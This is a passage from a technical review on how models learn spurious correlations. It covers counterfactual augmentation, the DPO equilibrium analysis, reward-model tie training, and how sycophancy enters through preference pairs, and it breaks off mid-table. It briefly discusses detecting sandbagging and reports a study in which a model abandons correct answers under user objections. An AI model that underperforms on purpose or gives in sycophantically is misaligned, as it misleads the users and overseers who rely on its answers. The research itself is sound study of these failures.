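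### Counterfactual examples written by people

If the conflict cells are empty, editing existing examples can fill them. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revised review is a *counterfactual example*, in which the intended concept changes and the rest of the text stays the same.

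Workers swapped adjectives, inserted qualifiers and changed ratings, for example from 3 stars to 8. More subtly, one worker changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic" in a description of a film's underground world, and another put a reviewer's praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it. The whole project, including a second task, cost about $10,800.

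Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives accuracy for a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test set | Linear, revised test set | BERT, original test set | BERT, revised test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
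| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

After training on original reviews, the linear classifier was no better than guessing on revised ones. It had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data they appeared about equally often with each label and no longer helped predict it. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because their training sets are the same size. When revised reviews made up half of the set, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews and 9 points higher on revised ones.

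The gain on revised reviews could partly come from the classifiers learning how these workers edit, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, classifiers trained on the combined set were more accurate than those trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

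Their second task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a standard dataset, the correct label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A network given only the hypotheses got 69% right, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy fell to 44%, as the researchers wanted, after training on a mixture of original and revised pairs, where one hypothesis could appear with different labels.

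BERT, which was given both sentences, scored 54.3% on revised premises after training on 500,000 original pairs and 64.6% after training on only 8,300 pairs, most of them revised. On original pairs, however, it scored 90.4% with the larger training set and 73.5% with the smaller one.

### When the edits are too similar

Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker turns "The two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children still matters, but the word "two" now appears with both labels, so it looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews. A model that ignores the number will accept "The three children are eating".

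Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out this problem for a linear model. Let the labels be $y = \pm 1$. Each original example with label $y$ gets an edited partner with label $-y$. If the editor leaves feature $j$ alone, it has the same value $x_j$ in both, and the pair's contribution to the feature's correlation with the label is

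$$x_j\,y + x_j\,(-y) = 0.$$

The sum is zero whether the feature is spurious or part of the intended concept. If the editor changes every relevant feature, the model learns exactly the right rule, even if no one has identified the spurious features. If the editor changes only some of them, the model drops the unedited relevant features along with the spurious ones. Joshi and He prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained on incompletely edited data does worse than one trained on unedited data when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. This holds even on test data where the spurious feature is useless.

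They found the same problem in real edits. They sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words or adding a negation, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on insertions, its accuracy was 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3% on negation edits after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Training on replaced phrases generalized much better, probably because this type is broad enough to include many of the others. With the number of examples held constant, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit.

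The benefit also shrank with more data and better models. SNLI edits improved accuracy on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Above that, ordinary examples did better. BERT's half-point gain from the edits was within the noise, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. Ordinary examples become more varied as their number grows, but the workers seem to have kept making the same few kinds of edits.

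Some edits even strengthened an existing correlation. An easy way to create a contradiction is to insert "not", so negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On test examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data. The edits also made sentences with many shared words more likely to be labeled "entailment".

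### Counterfactuals written by language models

Language models can write edits more cheaply than crowd workers, and with less repetition. *DISCO* (2022) compared GPT-3's counterfactuals for natural language inference with the human-written ones that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. About 83% of the edits in each set changed the label as intended. On a measure of repetition from 0 to 1, GPT-3's edits scored 0.23 and the human ones 0.79.

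Larger edits may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) kept the main content words of a film review and had a language model write a new sentence around them with the opposite sentiment. As training data, these rewrites beat earlier automatic methods, which swapped or deleted single words, on almost every test set, and beat human edits on most test sets from outside film reviews. Human edits were still better on tests made up of human edits, which fits the idea that models partly learn a style of editing. The rewrites were most useful when they stayed fairly similar to the original.

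Checking whether an edit has changed the label is hard at scale. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found that the measured success rate varied widely depending on which model judged the edits. Judges agreed best with people when they were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the task. *iFlip* (2026) gave the model feedback and let it try again, which nearly doubled the success rate compared with a single attempt but made the edits larger.

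Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated the search for suspicious phrases as well as the editing. The search gives each two-word phrase $w$ and label $l$ the score

$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. About a third of all pairs are contradictions, so the score is about $\log 1784 \times \log 3 \approx 8.2$, the highest for that label.

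GPT-5 mini then edited the premise and left the hypothesis, which contained the suspicious phrase, unchanged. For instance, it put two boys on a trampoline "inside", which made the hypothesis "The boys are outside" false. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if two language models approved it. Each suspicious phrase now occurred equally often in original pairs and in edited pairs with a different label.

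Before the new training, the model ELECTRA-Small got both members of a pair right 63.5% of the time. Training only on the pairs raised this to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. When half of the training data in each pass was a fresh random sample of ordinary examples, the model reached the same 81.0% on pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary examples fell only to 88.4%.

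The gain may be narrower than these figures suggest. The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs and targeted the same kind of phrase, so they could not reveal the failures that Joshi and He found on new types of edit. None of the edited pairs are labeled "neutral" either, so a model could learn that an edited style rules out that label.

### Editing the correlated concept instead

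An editor can also keep the intended concept fixed and change the correlated one. Feder and colleagues did this for medical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model trained to diagnose the condition may instead learn to recognize the caregiver's writing style. They generated versions of each note in other caregivers' styles while keeping the diagnosis. On notes from a different hospital, this raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training, and it outperformed reweighting and group DRO.

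A smaller experiment used restaurant reviews selected so that those mentioning food tended to have a particular rating. An ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 64% when this pattern changed, and reweighting raised it to 68%. Using a language model to rewrite the reviews to say more or less about the food, with similar reviews as a guide, raised it to 75%. Simply asking a language model for more examples gave 62%, which was lower than the ordinary classifier. Synthetic text therefore has to break the correlation to help, as the rewrites did by changing how much the reviews said about food.

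### Disambiguating data in pretraining

These remedies all change the task's own data, but data from an earlier stage of training might also determine which concept a model learns from ambiguous examples. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested this with grammar. In "The dogs bark", the verb agrees with both the subject and the nearest noun. "The dogs near the donkey bark" is a conflict example, because the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. A model trained without such examples could learn to make the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun.

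One study trained small language models from scratch in two stages. The first stage used English, German, Russian or Japanese text in which either none or half of the sentences were disambiguating. The second stage used English text with the disambiguating sentences removed. The study then tested whether the models preferred the correct verb in English sentences where the two rules disagree.

| First-stage language | Accuracy, ambiguous text only | Accuracy, half disambiguating text |
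|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even English had only a modest effect, although half of the first-stage text was disambiguating. A second benchmark with natural sentences confirmed the effect only for English. The models also seem to have tied the rule to particular words. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave every token a new identity in the second, the gain on the main benchmark shrank from 5.5 points to 0.8. With 1,000 tokens shared between the stages, the gain was 5.8 points.

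The models were very small, and most of their weights were frozen in the second stage to isolate what carried over from the first. A larger model in ordinary training might transfer more. For now, conflict examples in earlier training look like a weak substitute for including them in the task itself.

### Knowing the correlated concept and changing it alone

The main objection to data remedies is that someone has to know what the correlated concept is and be able to vary it separately. A developer who has not noticed that the lies in a dataset are emotional will not think of adding calm ones. Group DRO also requires every training example to be labeled for both concepts.

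Editing the intended concept avoids part of this requirement. The crowd workers who revised film reviews had no list of suspicious words, yet "horror" lost its predictive power. Joshi and He showed that the same happens to every feature that editors leave alone, whether or not anyone knows about it. But the editors have to change every aspect of the intended concept, which is probably harder for sycophancy than for the sentiment of a film review. Their edits also leave traces, and BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77% accuracy.

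Another approach is to use a model's mistakes to find the rare examples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Hill and colleagues describe a later variant that weights examples within each class in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the first model's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one at $p = 0.9$. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies rare examples by how a trained network responds to perturbed images. Rebalancing with these guesses raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the method flagged about twice as many images as it should have. This result comes from a single run on one dataset.

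These methods reduce but don't eliminate the need for cell labels. Developers still need some labelled conflict examples to choose between the resulting models, and Idrissi and colleagues found that the labels matter most for this choice. More importantly, the training data must contain conflict examples, because when the concepts are perfectly confounded, a model that has learned the wrong one makes no training errors that would reveal it.

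A statistical search like the one Román Jaimes used can find suspicious phrases, but it cannot show which of them are legitimate evidence. The list of suspicious phrases may also never end. *Competency Problems* (2021) proves that any bias in how people collect examples makes statistically significant correlations more likely as a dataset grows. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that balancing single words leaves correlations with combinations of words. For example, "not" and "good" could each be equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews while "not good" was still more common in unfavourable ones. Balancing every combination would leave the model with nothing to learn from, so somebody has to decide which correlations are acceptable.

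Changing one concept without changing the other can be difficult, even when the developer knows both. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model imitating this caregiver's style might add invented blood pressure readings to another patient's note, changing the medical content as well as the style. They reduced this risk by giving the model each patient's medications and test results. In simulations, even fairly inaccurate counterfactuals worked better than reweighting when the correlation was strong.

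Sometimes the developer cannot produce the missing examples. Suppose a team wants to train a classifier to detect sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability, but has no natural examples. If the team generates artificial ones, the classifier may learn to recognize artificial text instead of sandbagging. The team can easily fill one conflict cell with artificial examples of honest effort, but the other requires the natural examples of sandbagging it doesn't have. Training on three cells often worked in the feature-strength study, but the failures were mainly on weak safety concepts, and sandbagging may well be one of them.

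## Why preference training picks up correlated features

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from preference pairs, which can confound two concepts just as labelled examples can. If the better response in most pairs also has the more confident tone, training may reward tone along with correctness. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO does this. They conclude that almost any correlation is enough to cause the problem, and that more pairs from the same source will not fix it. Their proof sets aside one important exception.

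### DPO as logistic regression

The analysis describes each response by a list of numerical features, $\phi$. The causal features $\phi_c$ stand for the intended concept and determine how good the response is. The spurious features $\phi_s$ stand for the correlated concept. The model is log-linear, meaning that the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, where $\theta$ has one weight for each feature. Language models are more complicated, but in a log-linear model each weight measures how much the model relies on that feature.

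Let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model, $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that reference, and $z$ is the margin by which the model favours the winner. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs.

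Logistic regression has no general formula for its solution, so Moya and colleagues assume that margins are small. This is reasonable early in training, or when the two responses score about the same. The gradient contains the factor $1-\sigma(z)$, which is then close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. Averaged over all pairs, the gradient becomes

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\tilde\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

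The vector $\mu$ holds the winner's average lead on each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the second moments, which are the average squares and products of the differences. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Under the same approximation, the loss is $(z-2)^2/8$ plus a constant, so training behaves like a least-squares fit with a target margin of 2 for every pair.

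### Mean bias and leakage

Take one causal feature, correctness, and one spurious feature, confident tone. Scale them so that each difference has an average square of 1, let the average product of the two differences be 0.6, and set $\beta = 1$. The equilibrium is then a pair of equations:

$$\tilde\theta_c + 0.6\,\tilde\theta_s = 2\mu_c, \qquad 0.6\,\tilde\theta_c + \tilde\theta_s = 2\mu_s.$$

Suppose that winners lead by 0.4 on average in correctness. The weights depend on how far they also lead in tone.

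| Winners' average lead in tone | Weight on correctness | Weight on tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.24 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

Moya and colleagues distinguish two channels. One is *mean bias*. When winning responses have a more confident tone on average, the first gradient step raises the weight on tone. If the average difference in tone is 0.40, tone ends up with as much weight as correctness, even though tone has no effect on quality.

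The other channel is *leakage* through the correlation between the features, which occurs even when winners have no average lead in tone. Tone still gets a weight of −0.75 in that case because training tends to even out the margins, and winners lead in correctness by more in some pairs than in others. Where the lead in correctness is unusually large, the lead in tone tends to be large too, so the model learns to bring the margins closer together by scoring confident responses lower.

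Solving the equations for a general cross-moment $r$ gives

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - r\,\mu_c}{1-r^2}.$$

Mean bias enters through $\mu_s$ and leakage through $r\mu_c$. When the features are positively correlated, the two work against each other, and with a lead of 0.24 in tone they cancel exactly. (Typical margins in this example are between 0.8 and 1, at the edge of where the approximation is accurate. Halving both leads would halve the weights and margins without changing the pattern.)

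### When the spurious weight vanishes

The main theorem states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if winners have any average lead in the spurious features or if the cross-moment is nonzero. A lead of 0.24 meets both conditions, yet the weight on tone is zero. The theorem allows this exception because an appendix defines "generically" as "outside a set of measure zero". The proof notes that exact cancellation can occur but excludes it because it would have probability zero if the means and moments were drawn at random from a continuous range.

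Labels do not arise that way, however. The number 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, which is the lead in tone that winners should have if tone merely accompanies correctness and has no connection of its own with winning. With several features of each kind, the condition is

$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c,$$

where $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{sc}$ are the parts of $\Sigma$ that relate causal features to each other and to the spurious ones.

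Annotators who judge only by the causal features can easily produce such data. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of noisy preferences. For two responses with feature difference $d$, the first wins with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\dagger\cdot d)$, where $\theta^\dagger$ holds the annotators' own weights. Let $y$ be $+1$ if the first response wins and $-1$ if it loses, so that $\Delta\phi = y\,d$. For small margins the average of $y$ given $d$ is about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\theta^\dagger\cdot d$, and therefore

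$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[y\,d] \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d\,d^\top]\,\theta^\dagger = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger.$$

Substituting this into the equilibrium gives $\Sigma\tilde\theta = \Sigma\theta^\dagger$, so the learned weights equal the annotators' weights whenever $\Sigma$ is invertible. If the annotators give tone no weight, its learned weight is also zero, however strongly tone and correctness are correlated. This result does not depend on the small-margin approximation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood, the principle behind this loss, recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

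Moya and colleagues assume that the true weights generate the preference data and are zero on spurious features. With Bradley–Terry labels and small margins, this assumption puts the problem in the set their proof excludes. They reply, in effect, that the theory requires only the statistics of feature differences, not Bradley–Terry annotators. They read the theorem correctly, but it then doesn't establish how often real labels come close to cancellation. Their later paper on selecting ties repeats the claim that DPO exploits spurious correlations even with unlimited data, but omits the word "generically".

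In one of the paper's simulations, feature differences were drawn from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean, with no annotator involved, and the weights on spurious features settled close to the predicted values. In another, simulated annotators judged only by causal features that were correlated with the spurious ones. During 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights rose past the prediction and then drifted down, but ended above it. The paper attributes the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the approximation.

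The linear equations also give a rise followed by a decline when the final weight is zero. In the example with a lead of 0.24, gradient descent in small steps raises the weight on tone to about 0.19 before lowering it towards zero. At that peak, the weight on correctness is about 0.49. A short training run could therefore leave a model with a reliance on tone that a longer run would have removed. The same pattern weakens a separate argument in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), which infers from the sign of the gradient that DPO increasingly overfits to a spurious feature. The gradient can push a weight up early in training even if the weight ends at zero.

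### What the result depends on

A spurious weight therefore lasts only if training departs from the ideal case in some way. The most obvious departure is that annotators respond to the spurious feature themselves. If they like a confident tone, preferred responses will score higher on tone than rejected ones by more than correctness explains, perhaps by 0.40 instead of 0.24. One of the paper's simulations has annotators of this kind, and the nonzero spurious weight there accurately fits the labels.

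The model may also be worse than the annotators at detecting quality. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes the case where irrelevant variables merely accompany the true reward from the case where the true reward depends on features the learner cannot observe. Suppose a model can only roughly tell whether a proof is correct, and tone tracks correctness closely. Tone then helps predict which proof the annotators prefer, even given the model's estimate of correctness, so even a statistically ideal learner would use it. This is probably common in language models, since tone is much easier to detect in a text than the validity of an argument.

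Even with perfect labels and features, a strong correlation makes the two weights slow to separate. In the two-feature example, gradient descent corrects the difference between the weights at $(1-r)/(1+r)$ times the speed at which it corrects their sum. This ratio is 1/4 at $r = 0.6$ and about 1/200 at $r = 0.99$. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model for one pass over 5,000 hotel comparisons in which irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby, had a correlation strength of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The labels always followed the true value, but the model still lost much of its accuracy when the correlation was reversed. Slow separation of the weights may partly explain this loss.

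At $r = 1$ the confounding is perfect, $\Sigma$ is no longer invertible, and the theorem does not apply. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. One of the paper's reward-learning experiments has this form, because its spurious feature differs between two items only when one particular causal feature also differs. This ambiguity explains the spurious weight in that experiment without mean bias or leakage.

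### Why more data from the same source may not help

Both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from that source makes the estimates more precise but does not change the averages themselves. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall in deployment into two parts. The estimation error is the gap between the trained model and one trained on unlimited data from the same source, and it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The shift error is the gap between that unlimited-data model and the best model for deployment, and more data from the same source does not reduce it.

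The harm from the shift depends on how the correlation changes. With weights of 0.5 on both features, the average margin in training is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. It falls to 0.2 if winners in deployment have no lead in tone, and to zero if they trail by 0.4. If the lead stays the same, the reliance on tone does no harm. By contrast, a model with a weight of −0.75 on tone does worse if winners in deployment begin to lead in tone. A lead of 0.4 lowers its average margin from 0.5 to 0.2.

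This argument assumes that the spurious weight would be nonzero even with unlimited data. When it would be zero, as with a lead of 0.24, more pairs do help, because any spurious weight left after training is estimation error.

In the clearest experiment on data size, Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of simulated responses. Each response had a hidden quality score, and a Bradley–Terry model labelled the pairs using those scores. Ten causal features and eleven spurious ones each correlated with quality to some degree, and a fixed random network mixed them before the trained network saw them. On test pairs in which the spurious correlations were reversed, the trained network's accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, so the network was following the spurious features even when they favoured the worse response.

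This outcome is unsurprising given the design. Each causal feature was quality plus noise as large as the variation in quality itself, while one of the spurious features tracked quality with almost no noise. The best predictor of the training labels therefore had to rely on that spurious feature, and more data would not change this. The experiment is good evidence that scale does not help when the correlated concept is easier to measure than the intended one. It does not test whether DPO keeps relying on a spurious feature when the intended concept can be measured equally well.

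In a linear experiment in the paper, the labels depended only on the causal features, yet with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy under reversed correlations levelled off just below chance. This result is harder to explain, because logistic regression should have recovered the causal weights from so much data. The experiment capped the size of the weights, which can spread some weight onto correlated features, but that alone would probably not push accuracy below chance.

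Moya and colleagues propose fixing the problem at its source by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses with balanced labels.

### Whether another training objective avoids the problem

In this analysis, reward models have the same problem. Training a linear reward model on preference pairs uses the same loss with $\beta = 1$ and a reference of zero, so the same equilibrium applies. Other training objectives are not equivalent in this way.

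*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. DPO uses both. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. The researchers trained 162 models by applying each objective to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine training sets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data.

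Some patterns were irrelevant additions, such as a date that appeared only in correct answers. Others narrowed the data, for instance by using only mathematics problems whose correct answers ranged from 1 to 5. The tests used a wider range of examples than the training data.

No objective was best on every task. In mathematics, DPO and KTO were more accurate than SFT at both levels of contamination. On questions about a document, SFT often scored about 40 to 48% on sets with an added word or date, compared with 30 to 34% for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that reproducing a whole answer teaches a model to use the document, while preference methods put too much emphasis on any token that separates good answers from bad. They did not test this explanation. On two of the three instruction-following sets, accuracy was very low under almost every method.

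These rankings mainly reflect accuracy, which is only loosely related to how much a model relies on the spurious pattern. A method can score higher on document questions because it is better at the task. Shuieh and colleagues report that SFT had higher accuracy overall on these questions, but that its accuracy fell more sharply between 10% and 90%. The study also had no uncontaminated training set as a baseline.

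Increasing the contamination from 10% to 90% did not always reduce accuracy, and in some mathematics runs SFT improved. The linear analysis suggests one reason why the share might matter less than expected for DPO. Suppose an added word appears only in the winner in a share $p$ of the pairs and makes no difference in the rest. The winner's average lead on this feature is $p$, and so is the average square of the difference. Leaving the other features aside, the equilibrium weight is

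$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{p} = \frac{2}{\beta},$$

which is the same for 10% as for 90%. The word never appears in a loser, so even the less contaminated set contains no pair that counts against it.

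## Training on contrasting and tied pairs

A developer can also choose which examples a model compares during training. If paired examples share one concept but differ in the other, the model can learn from the comparison which concept matters.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss makes a model represent some examples more alike and others less alike. To separate code from language, take a Spanish program as the starting example, or anchor. An English program is its positive, because the two share only the intended concept. A Spanish essay is its negative, because the two share only the correlated concept. Let $z$, $z_p$ and $z_n$ be the representations of the anchor, the positive and a negative, each scaled to length 1. A common form of the loss is

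$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and the model mostly represents language, so that the anchor has a similarity of 0.2 to the English program and 0.8 to the Spanish essay. The loss is then 1.46. If the two similarities change places, it falls to 0.26.

An early method of this kind, *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its predictions in place of labels for the correlated concept. A classifier that relies on language will label an English program "prose", and this error identifies the program as a useful positive for a Spanish program. The method then trains a second model on the resulting groups with a contrastive loss and an ordinary classification loss.

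For an anchor from an agreeing cell, the positive and the negative both come from the conflict cells. Under perfect confounding those cells are empty, so this method cannot work, and neither can other methods that rely on a first model's mistakes.

### When a contrast carries in an unwanted trait

DPO relies on contrast too. The two responses in a preference pair usually differ in many ways, and a model can learn from any of them.

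*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a rise in sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, to such differences. In each test, the model first answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then objected, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% of the time after it.

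The preference data contain almost nothing that resembles this test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected response do what the user asks.

The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. This is an easy way to get pairs that differ in quality, but the large model also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

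Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of writers. Let $s_C$ and $s_R$ be the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and the rejected responses. The quantity $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The form of DPO suggests why. When one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, the score that best explains the labels is

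$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

which measures how much more likely response $y$ is to come from the first model than from the second. Training on this score favours anything that the first model does more often. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic in this study, so the correlation alone cannot fully separate a writer's sycophancy from its general ability.

The contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters more than the preferred responses alone. Training the model to imitate only the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other objectives that use both preferred and rejected responses produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a data attribution method made little difference, which suggests that the effect comes from small contributions from examples across the whole dataset.

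The responses in the other large part of the data came from 23 models, and GPT-4.1 chose the preferred responses. Training on this part alone had less than half the effect of training on the full dataset. Mixing responses from different models probably weakens the correlation between quality and sycophancy without removing it, because the better responses still tend to come from larger models.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

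A contrast is cleaner if the two responses differ only in a quality the developer wants. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) built such pairs to train reward models, using a method they call Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair, and nobody has to list the spurious features to create it.

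Rewriting still has side effects. A clearer answer may also be longer, so these pairs could teach a reward model to favour length. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, labelled "tie", by moving two answers to an unrelated question. Suppose one answer explains tides briefly and vaguely, and the other explains them clearly and at length. Neither answers a question about baking bread, so a good reward model should score them equally on that question despite the difference in length.

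If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a neutral pair is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. (The published formula for the total loss has a minus sign before this term, which would reward large differences. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite effect.) Before the final training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

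A reward model trained on neutral pairs with irrelevant questions could still learn to check relevance first, ignoring length when both answers are irrelevant but favouring the longer answer when both are relevant.

The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table gives accuracy for reward models that are based on Gemma-2-9B and compare two responses directly. RRM is an earlier method that also trains on ties between responses to other prompts.

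| | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM on six combinations of base model and type of reward model. Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, and its safety score was 6.5 to 12.4 points higher. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six combinations.

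A second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the test items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome gained up to 9.1 points there and did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration. Much of that lead seems to come from Crome being a better reward model in general, since its accuracy dropped by 19.8% from the original benchmark to the altered one, only a little less than RRM's 21.5%.

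Every version with neutral pairs beat the single-quality pairs alone. Neutral pairs made with irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best version used ties between answers to the same question. A language model made these ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style.

### How tie training works

Moya and colleagues' equilibrium analysis predicts that models will rely on spurious features, and they use ties of this second kind to reduce that reliance. The two responses in each tie differ in the correlated concept. For example, one might be a confident version of a correct answer and the other a hesitant version of the same answer. They label one response the winner by coin flip, then add the ties to the ordinary preference pairs and train with unmodified DPO.

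Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the confident response. With a fair coin, the average loss is $\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = \log(2\cosh(m/2))$. At $m = 2$, the loss is 0.13 when the coin picks the confident response and 2.13 when it picks the other, for an average of 1.13. At $m = 0$, the average is 0.69. The gradient on the margin is also larger in magnitude when the coin picks the other response (0.88 compared with 0.12), so over many flips the margin shrinks towards zero.

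Each training pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that feature. Two equally correct responses don't differ in correctness, so a tie doesn't directly change the correctness weight. In the linear model, ties act like a penalty on the tone weight alone.

The earlier example with correctness and tone shows the effect, in the case where $\mu_c = \mu_s = 0.4$ and $r = 0.6$. Let $\kappa$ be the number of ties per ordinary pair, times the average squared difference in tone within a tie. For small margins and $\beta = 1$, the weights become

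$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - r\mu_c)}{1-r^2+\kappa}, \qquad \tilde\theta_c = 2\mu_c - r\,\tilde\theta_s.$$

| Training data | Weight on correctness | Weight on tone |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.50 | 0.50 |
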